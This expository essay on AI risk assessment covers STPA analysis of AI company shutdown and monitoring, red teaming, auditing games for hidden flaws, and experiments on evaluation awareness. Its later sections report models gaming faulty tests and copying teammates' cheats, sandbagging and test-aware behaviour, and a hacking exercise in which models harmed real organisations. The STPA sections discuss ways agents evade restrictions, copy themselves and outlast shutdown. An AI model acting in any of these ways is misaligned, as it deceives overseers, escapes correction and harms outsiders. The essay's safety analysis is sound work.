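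Each step matters only if the one before it fails, so the whole case is much stronger than any single calculation. The study gave no probability of disaster, but Mangano put it below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). When an estimate is that small, the chance that the argument is flawed matters far more than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues praised the study's structure but did not think it should settle the question.

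Another problem, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in 2005, is that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe. Suppose that in one universe they never destroy planets, and in another they destroy 999 of every 1,000. Everyone in the second universe lives on a planet that survived, so they see the same unbroken history as people in the first. By then the American collider had been running for five years on a safety argument that did not account for this.

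The evidence from white dwarfs largely avoids this problem, because astronomers would survive to notice if white dwarfs were missing. But some imagined disasters would spread at the speed of light and leave no observers. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate the risk of these. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, although this figure also depends on a model of when planets form.

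The same caution applies to Trinity. If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would be alive to discuss their decision, so the world's survival is weak evidence of how good their reasoning was. The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence, because people would have survived to see a worrying result.

### What a calculation in advance needs

LA-602 could settle the question because well-tested physics applied to conditions nobody had yet produced. Teller had used much of the same theory to study fusion in stars. The calculation also needed few inputs and left a wide safety margin. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in an accelerator as in a fireball.

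AI researchers do not describe anything comparable for AI. Jackson and colleagues doubted that nuclear methods carry over unchanged, mainly because there is no bound on how a general-purpose system might fail. Developers can predict fairly well how a larger model's average error on text will fall, but they cannot predict from this what the model will do in a new situation. Unlike nitrogen, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

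*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decisions about AI have to rely on rough and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that experts' estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. This makes Ord and colleagues' formula less important for AI than for colliders, because the formula mainly corrects arguments that a risk is negligible, and for superintelligent AI there is no calculation like LA-602 to correct.

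Even a good theory of AI behaviour might not be enough. Nielsen mainly worries that superintelligent AI will rapidly discover dangerous technologies that the laws of physics already allow, just as they allowed the lithium-7 reaction before anyone expected it. An AI system that did exactly what its users wanted could still discover such technologies.

Developers can use worst-case calculations for narrower questions, where the limit comes from physics or engineering rather than the model's intentions. Suppose a model's files take up a trillion bytes, and the computers holding them have a single outside connection that carries 1,000 bits a second. Copying all the files out over that connection would take about 250 years, however capable the model is. But the calculation covers only that connection, so it no longer applies if an engineer plugs in a portable drive.

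## STPA: analysing how control can fail, from aircraft to AI companies

Nobody has a theory of AI agents as reliable as the physics that ruled out a burning atmosphere, but engineers can still study the arrangements around an agent, such as who may shut it down and how they would know when to do so. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts diagram who or what gives commands in a system and what information comes back, then look for ways the commands could become dangerous. They can do this from a design, before anything has gone wrong.

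### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA in the early 2000s from a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines are supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. A broken part can cause this, but it can also occur when every part works as its designers intended. By contrast, a fault tree, which nuclear engineers use, traces an accident back to broken parts and individual mistakes.

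John Thomas, also of MIT, gives the example of an Airbus A320 whose software held back the thrust reversers on landing. Thrust reversers help a plane to brake but are dangerous in the air, so the software allows them only when sensors show that the plane is on the ground. Nothing had broken, but the designers' rule for recognising a landing did not fit this one. In Thomas's example of a Learjet 60, the tyres disintegrated during take-off and damaged the sensors on the landing gear. The pilots tried to stop, but software that was working as designed made the accident worse. It treated the plane as airborne, overrode their command for reverse thrust and increased the engines' thrust instead. Both pilots and two passengers died.

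A good record can hide this kind of flaw. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself after one piece of software misread a number from another, as Holthaus recounts in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. The designers trusted the software that misread the number because it had worked well in the Ariane 4.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, lists four things a person or system must have to control a process: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. The operators at Three Mile Island had a goal and could act on the reactor, but they could not observe it reliably.

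### The four steps

Falzone and Treynor Sloss use a Google tool that saves computing capacity as an example to explain the method. Each of Google's internal services has a quota of capacity, and the tool automatically reduces the quota if the service consistently uses less than it.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an outage, and the hazard is that a service has less capacity than it needs. They then invert the hazard to get the safety requirement that the tool must never reduce a quota below what the service is using.

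Next they draw the control structure. The tool sends commands to the quota system, which returns figures on how much each service uses. A fuller diagram would include the engineers who can overrule the tool. According to Holthaus, a typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. A diagram with only four boxes was enough to show that a piece of software lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

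The analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. They use these categories to examine commands, just as HAZOP analysts use guide words to examine flows and pressures.

| How the command is unsafe | Example with the quota tool |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The tool does not cancel a planned reduction after a service becomes busier |
| Given wrongly | It reduces a quota below what the service needs |
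| Given at the wrong time or out of order | It reduces a quota just before the busiest hour of the day |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps reducing a quota after the spare capacity has gone |

Falzone and Treynor Sloss discuss the quota that is too low for the service. The other three examples are only illustrations.

Finally, the analysts build scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could still fail. The tool might issue the wrong command despite having correct information, or because its information is wrong or missing. Its command might also never reach the quota system, or the quota system might not respond properly. One notable scenario involved Google's complicated calculation of how much each service was using. If the result was too low, the tool would reduce the service's quota, as it was designed to do.

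In 2021 this happened to an important service. The tool received a figure that was far too low and planned a large reduction. It was designed to wait several weeks before making such a change so that somebody could intervene, but nobody had set it up to send an alert. The reduction went ahead and caused a significant outage. Holthaus, apparently describing the same case, gives the delay as 30 days. During the delay the system was in a hazardous state that an engineer could have corrected, had anyone known.

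### Evidence from Google and aviation

Google tried STPA in a pilot study, which Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found several defects. Catching these defects earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for perhaps five person-months of work, if part-time meant half-time.

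But checking an analysis against known incidents doesn't test whether it can predict new ones. The analysts, or the colleagues who explained the system to them, may already have known where it had failed. Someone also has to judge whether a finding matches an incident, and a vaguely worded finding will match easily. A count of matches also doesn't show how many other findings would never have caused trouble but would still have taken the company's time. And finding a defect prevents an incident only if somebody fixes it in time, which the owners of the Texas City refinery repeatedly failed to do. A stricter test would record the findings, keep them from the people running the system, and count how many of the next incidents they covered. A company could hardly do that with a serious defect, since it would have to leave the defect in place.

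Google has since used the method more widely. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of scenarios, and that engineers reduced the risks before they led to outages. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) says that using the method at the design stage has prevented major incidents. In a later talk about software that publishes road closures on Google Maps, Klein (2025) again recommended starting at that stage. These are better examples of foresight than the pilot, but nobody can observe an outage that didn't happen, and the people counting them work for the team that promotes the method.

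A project for the US Federal Aviation Administration came closer to a fair test. Experts from that agency, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real aviation systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with safety problems found in operation, which neither set of analysts had known about. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* that the participants found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed.

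This is the best evidence for the method, but it has weaknesses. The key findings summarise the participants' opinions and do not include counts of the flaws each method found or missed. Thomas helped write the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. A second analysis will usually find something new, whatever the method. The two defence contractors that used HAZOP still had very different lists halfway through their projects. To show that STPA itself made the difference, the organisers would have needed another team to repeat the standard assessment.

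Most of the participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The cause was already well known by the time of the project, so this opinion has the same weakness as the Google pilot.

STPA is also hard to learn. Holthaus found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw useful control structures. About half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems. An AI company that wanted quick results would therefore need to hire experienced analysts, who would have to learn how the company works.

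### A shutdown that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's software. They based the company on documents that AI developers have published, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what its agents can do. They were most concerned about the company losing control of its own code or infrastructure.

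One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the abilities or independence of the model in use. This could happen suddenly if the company starts using a new model while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.

The control structure used by Carlucci and colleagues has a safety and security team at the top, then software engineers, then the AI agent, and the company's code at the bottom. People control the agent, which in turn controls the code. The researchers examined seven commands and found 22 ways they could be unsafe. In one of these, the safety team orders an agent shut down only after it has produced harmful output.

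They then looked for causes. Staff may know they should stop the agent but be delayed by the company's procedure for approving a shutdown. Feedback may arrive late because a warning is waiting in a queue, or the warning may get lost among routine data. Even a prompt shutdown may be too late if automated systems have already picked up the harmful output and passed it on.

An example shows why it helps to separate these causes. Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing agents' work after a session ends, and a case can take about 30 minutes to reach a person. Some agents work for hours or even a day. Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour session at 9 a.m. and does something harmful at 10. The session ends at 5 p.m., a reviewer sees the case at 5:30, and managers take an hour to approve a shutdown. The order comes at 6:30, eight and a half hours after the harmful act. Faster approval could save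 at most one hour, while checking the agent as it works could save seven.

The company could also slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up, which Carlucci and colleagues include among their requirements. Quicker shutdowns carry risks, however. An agent stopped halfway through an operation may leave the code corrupted, and after a few false alarms staff may hesitate to give or obey the next order. The analysis therefore also lists a command to shut down a normally working agent as unsafe.

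This danger can arise even if the model has no bad intentions and no part breaks. The staff could follow every procedure correctly and still act too late.

### What AI companies leave unsaid

Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to examine how AI companies say they govern their models. STECA is meant for early descriptions of a system, written before there is a detailed design. The researchers combined developers' safety frameworks and reports with legal requirements into a single description, then checked whether each control had someone responsible for it and a way to tell whether it worked.

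They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents cover monitoring, access controls and code review in much more detail than who sets the policies behind them. For example, they describe restrictions on the commands an agent may run without saying who keeps those restrictions up to date. The documents also don't name anyone responsible for reporting incidents to the regulator or for the catastrophic risk assessments that California law requires.

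The most worrying gap concerns who can reverse a decision to use a model. The documents authorise an executive-level safety officer to approve temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with the authority to narrow that use. The imbalance is slightly smaller than this suggests, because their list of controls also allows the safety officer to restrict deployment when making scaling decisions. The documents also allow the company to pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops, but they do not specify who would give that order. If nobody in particular is responsible for giving it, the order is likely to come late under pressure.

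These gaps are in the public record, so a company may well have filled them internally. The generic company is also a composite, so its gaps need not match those of any one developer. But outsiders can't check a safeguard that a company hasn't described publicly, and naming the person who can withdraw a model would burden a company very little.

### Safeguards that weaken through ordinary use

A company could fill all these gaps and still become less safe. To study how, Carlucci and colleagues used safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts divide the work into activities and consider how small, ordinary variations in several of them could combine into an accident.

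They identified a drift in which staff grant more exceptions to an agent's restrictions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change may be reasonable, but the same pressures to work faster and trust the agent weaken all the safeguards together. The Texas City operators drifted in a similar way as they became used to overfilling the tower.

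In another pattern, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may check whether the code does what the agent says, rather than whether it is safe. Over months, agents also write more of the company's tests and documentation, which reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent bias, it ends up in the tests that should detect it.

FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work. Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, so they have shown how such drift could happen but not that it does. A company could check for it by tracking, for example, how many exceptions it has granted, how old they are, and how long staff take to act on an alarm. The researchers suggest publishing summaries of these figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence.

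STPA and FRAM come from rival schools. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) disputes Hollnagel's theory of safety. According to *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post about the disagreement, Leveson thinks a system that depends on people adapting to the unexpected is dangerous, because its designers have not controlled the hazards properly. Resilience engineers reply that complex systems are too messy to run any other way. The disagreement resembles Wildavsky's choice between anticipation and resilience. The improvised cooling at Browns Ferry supports the resilience engineers, but the operators there had time to improvise, and people overseeing an AI agent that can do a day's damage in minutes might not.

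### Connecting loss of control to the features of AI

STPA's general categories do not describe what is peculiar about AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In their definition, somebody or something has lost control of a system with controls if the system goes outside its safety constraints, the limits within which it has to stay. The definition covers a malfunctioning chatbot as well as a superintelligence, so engineers can start work on systems that exist now. It also counts a breach as loss of control whether somebody corrects it in five minutes or nobody can ever correct it.

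Barrett and colleagues' main contribution is a list of prompts for analysts, who go around the control loop and consider how the controller makes decisions, what it assumes about the process, how the process responds, and whether sensors and commands work on time. For each point, the list gives features of AI that could cause trouble. They demonstrate the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

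The list covers one simple control loop with an AI in it. Barrett and colleagues postpone work on systems with several AI agents, no single controller, or an AI that changes its own training. These omissions matter a good deal because some AI companies already run agents in parallel and let them share findings. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the approach would work for AI at or above human level, and say there can be no evidence on this yet.

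Loss of control can be active, where an AI undermines its overseers, or passive, where people stop overseeing it properly. STPA seems better suited to the passive kind, because most of its diagram consists of people, procedures and information, which engineers have long analysed.

### Objections to the method

Different analysts will produce different results. Carlucci and colleagues accept that others could derive different control structures and hazards from the same documents. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) noted that the method had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. Thomas has since proposed a more systematic way of building scenarios, and a standards body published an STPA standard in 2025. The usual reply is that the diagrams at least make each judgement visible so that others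 can challenge it, but this helps only if the challengers know something the first team did not.

The lists can also become too long to use. Even with such a simple diagram, Carlucci and colleagues produced about 250 scenarios. They used one language model to help generate them and another to group them into 35 general types, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced which scenarios got attention.

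STPA doesn't produce the probabilities that would make a long list easier to handle. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because figures based on public documents would look more reliable than they were. This is reasonable, but a company still has to decide what to fix first, and nuclear risk assessment did help owners do that. The company could start with causes shared by several unsafe commands, such as missing or delayed feedback, which contributes to four of the 22. This is only a partial answer, because a common cause isn't necessarily the most dangerous one.

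Because STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, it is also hard to know when to stop looking for problems. *Safe by design?* discusses a talk by Leveson on whether engineers can ever assure people that a system is safe, under the heading "All we can do is find problems". A company that has fixed every problem on its list may still have missed others.

In STPA, each controller has a picture of the process it controls and a rule for choosing commands. Analysts can learn both by asking a manager or reading ordinary software, but nobody can write them down for a large AI model. Analysts can consider the possibility that an agent writes code with a hidden weakness and ask who would notice, but STPA cannot show whether the agent is likely to do so. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend using STPA alongside tests of models.

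Perhaps the most serious objection is that an agent may work against its safeguards. FRAM assumes that the people and machines in a system are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. The developers' documents they used already describe agents getting around restrictions, for instance by disguising text or calling on other copies of the same model. STPA handles this problem better because its scenarios include false feedback, an agent that acts quickly when it detects a shutdown order, and processes that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. But listing these possibilities one at a time doesn't show how a capable opponent would combine them.

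### Who can still give an order?

STPA doesn't require an earlier accident in the system under study. An analyst can ask what would happen if a command came too late, even if that command has always come on time. Past failures still inform the answers. Leveson helped write reports on several major accidents, including Texas City and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Some of the causes that Carlucci and colleagues list, such as too much trust in automation, are familiar from other industries.

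The method needs people who can still issue commands and enforce them. For each of their eight hazards, Carlucci and colleagues wrote three requirements: keep the system out of the hazardous state, return it to safety if it gets there, and repair the damage if losses follow. Under the eight repair requirements, the company must halt the model, review everything it did and undo the harm. Nobody could do this after an unrecoverable failure, so safety would depend entirely on the other 16 requirements.

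One of the eight hazards comes close to that point. In it, the company has come to depend on an agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown. If losses follow, the requirements call for other ways to stop the agent, such as cutting its network connection or cancelling its passwords. This depends on at least one of them still working. If the agent has copied itself to computers the company doesn't own, the company can no longer give it a command that has any effect, and a better control diagram won't help.

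The analysis is most useful well before then, because the company can use it to identify which change would remove somebody's power to stop the system, and decline to make that change. Staff could also rehearse by ordering the shutdown of a harmless agent without warning and timing it, which would reveal slow approvals and missing contacts. A fast shutdown would show that the people and procedures work, but not that they could stop an agent that resisted shutdown.

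## Red teaming and other tests of AI models before release

An STPA can show that a company has no reliable way to stop an AI agent, but not whether the agent would ever do something that needed stopping. To find that out, developers have to run the model and try to make it misbehave. They try to do this early, in a setting where people would survive the failure.

Red teaming and other tests before release let developers learn from incidents they cause deliberately, so they do not have to wait for a disaster. The testers normally survive these failures and can apply what they learn, and they have a full record of what the model did. But the lessons are useful only if failures after release resemble the ones in the tests, and ensuring that is much harder than causing failures in a test.

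### Attacks by people and by other models

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail before others do or before its release. With a chatbot, they might look for wording that gets it to answer a request it should refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long this takes. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that AISI's red teamers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for an earlier generation of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

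Several hours of work will discourage a casual attacker, but it is a small obstacle for an organised group, which needs only one method that works and can then share it. An attacker who knows a trick that AISI's team had not thought of could also be much faster.

Developers also use models to test other models, because people cannot conduct and read thousands of conversations. Typically, one model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source framework for such tests. AISI used it to build a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. AISI has also run simulations to test whether pre-release versions of two Claude models would sabotage safety research. Such sabotage would be especially bad to discover late, because the flawed research could make later models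 less safe without anyone noticing.

Automated testers can cover far more situations than people can, but they may share blind spots with the model they test, as may monitors built from similar models.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Capability tests measure how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved or somebody misused it. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

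Developers usually compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model between the two, with some uncertainty. The company released the general version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

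For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on demanding scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model was 8.4 days. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

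The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it. Each model scores a little higher than the last, and people decide by intuition whether it has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this has mostly led to good decisions, but is not convinced that it will give warning of the model that matters. The complaint seems fair, because a threshold written in words leaves room for judgement when a company has a finished product to sell.

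These tests do not require an earlier disaster, but someone has to know which abilities are dangerous. For weapons and cyberattacks, that knowledge comes partly from harm people have already done to each other.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, as it normally did, and the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public models were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three similar cases, in which Claude models gained access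 to three organisations' systems.

AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests and investigated. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its work. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

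This is the ordinary cycle of learning from accidents, and it moved faster than is usual in the chemical industry. But AISI could learn from a badly contained test only because the model did limited damage. With a sufficiently dangerous model, the testers would need to get the containment right the first time, which is the same problem the test was supposed to solve.

### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

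A model may score poorly on a capability test because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it unsuitable tools or instructions, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers have methods for telling these causes apart, but they can't validate the methods on an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether it has abilities the test missed.

Researchers therefore train models with a flaw they have chosen. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists use to study disease. In an auditing game, one team plants the flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic ran a game like this in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective. That December, AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

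A failure in such a game shows that the method can miss at least one real flaw. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz took a test with a deliberately flawed model as confirmation that a misaligned model could get through all of Anthropic's pre-release checks. Mowshowitz still trusted Anthropic's favourable judgement of the model it was about to release, because that model did not seem capable enough to pass the checks while misaligned, whether by luck or design.

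Success at finding planted flaws is harder to interpret, because auditors may be worse at finding flaws that arise by accident in training. Suppose they find nine out of ten planted flaws and never raise a false alarm. They then examine a new model that has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and they find nothing. If they are equally good at finding accidental flaws, the chance that the model is flawed falls to about 1%. If they find only three in ten, it falls to about 7%.

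Nobody can measure how good auditors are at finding accidental flaws, because nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered. There are reasons to expect auditors to do worse with these than in the game. Players know that there is a flaw, much as the engineers who used a HAZOP to explain the water tank's collapse knew that it had collapsed. They also know when they have finished. Training that plants a flaw may also leave traces that an accidental flaw would not, such as an odd reaction to a particular topic. On the other hand, a flaw that a team has worked hard to hide might be harder to find than any that ordinary training would produce.

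Auditing games therefore work well for rejecting weak methods but poorly for certifying a model. They also cover only flaws that the planting team could think of, so auditors get no practice at finding kinds of failure the team never imagined.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some failures do not show up when testers examine one model at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating passes between AI agents that can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and planned analysis before running them.

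Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code contained a mistake that made every correct solution fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that treated particular test inputs specially, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected counted as cheating.

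When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each entry accepted or rejected based on whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could come from the problems themselves. An agent could see a real teammate's cheat only on a problem where another agent had already cheated, and agents may have been more likely to cheat on those problems anyway. Vaid addressed this in later experiments by planting the record of a cheat. For the model used in most of the experiments, a single planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

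The starting figure of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence without seeing an example, compared with four of 68 who did not read the sentence. How often agents cheat when working alone therefore depends a good deal on how the task is worded.

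| What the agents saw | Share that cheated | Comparison group | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Only honest work | 4% |
| One planted cheat, accepted | 96% | No cheat | 44% |
| A planted cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% | The same cheat, still accepted | 96% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% | A new problem, after an empty record | 32% |
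| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. Agents seem to have found in the record both a working method and permission to use it. Warnings from honest agents helped far more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been recorded as accepted.

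Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The results do not show how often a first cheat arises in real companies, or whether other kinds of misbehaviour spread in the same way. Even so, the experiments are a good example of finding a failure on a small scale. They used some computing time, harmed nobody, and suggest inexpensive precautions. For instance, a company could label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and let a warning reach the team before it applies that label.

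The experiments built on earlier failures. Researchers already knew that single agents cheat in this way, and Vaid took the faulty problems from an existing benchmark. Vaid then put this familiar fault into a new setting. Testers can do that without waiting for an accident, but it helps only with dangers whose parts somebody has already noticed.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of passing every trial would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials.

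That may be good enough for a fault that only annoys users, but if a company runs a million sessions a day, a rate just under the limit would still allow almost 3,000 failures daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials. If a single failure would be unrecoverable, even that rate may be far too high, because it would allow about one failure a day.

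The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same test usually are not. If Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest responses were independent, they would put its rate of cheating below about 3.5%. But Vaid's groups of 84 usually consisted of 14 problems run six times each. If a model cheats on either every run of a problem or none, the extra runs add almost no information, and 14 problems without cheating show only that the model would cheat on fewer than about 19% of similar problems.

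Most importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those of the trials. On one problem in Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which would put the rate of cheating below 0.1% if their choices had been independent. On another problem, where honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% within three rounds of the planted cheat. Anyone who had tested only the first problem would have badly underestimated the risk.

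### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can make the model's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Such awareness has become very common. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

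A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own figure for the same model comes closer to measuring whether awareness of a test affects behaviour. An AI investigator used tools that read the model's internal state to examine each transcript from an automated audit. A second model then scored, from 1 to 10, how strongly awareness of a test had influenced the audited model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

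The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. They are also not directly comparable with older results. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in roughly 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about Anthropic's published results. In them, the company acknowledges that awareness lowers its confidence in its tests, but gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

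The size of the discount could matter a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 960 out of 1,000 trials as tests, only the other 40 can reveal the problem, and there is a 67% chance that none of them will. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the testers would report a failure rate below 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate in use.

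There is some evidence of an effect in this direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also on LessWrong, tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a situation designed to tempt models to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the situation as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have weaknesses in its grading. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, who did the work in a couple of days and chose the most revealing change from an earlier study.

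Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation to examine what had gone wrong. It found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of the test. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

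Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a flaw, even if the model thought nothing was real. That seems right, since a model could also mistake a real situation for a test and behave badly there. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because a flawed model would then have a reason to behave well.

Testers can try to make their tests more convincing. AISI's simulation of a coding agent substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test, compared with Petri alone. Anthropic does not mind if Claude notices a test, but asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If that worked, awareness would do no harm. This is hard to confirm by testing, because testers would need to know how the model behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it.

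### From test results to a safety case

After testing a model, a developer still has to decide whether to release it. One way to justify the decision is with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other dangerous industries later adopted it, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies.

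The argument divides a broad claim, such as that the model will not cause a catastrophe, into narrower claims that evidence can support. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm. One is that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of their behaviour. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment test results.

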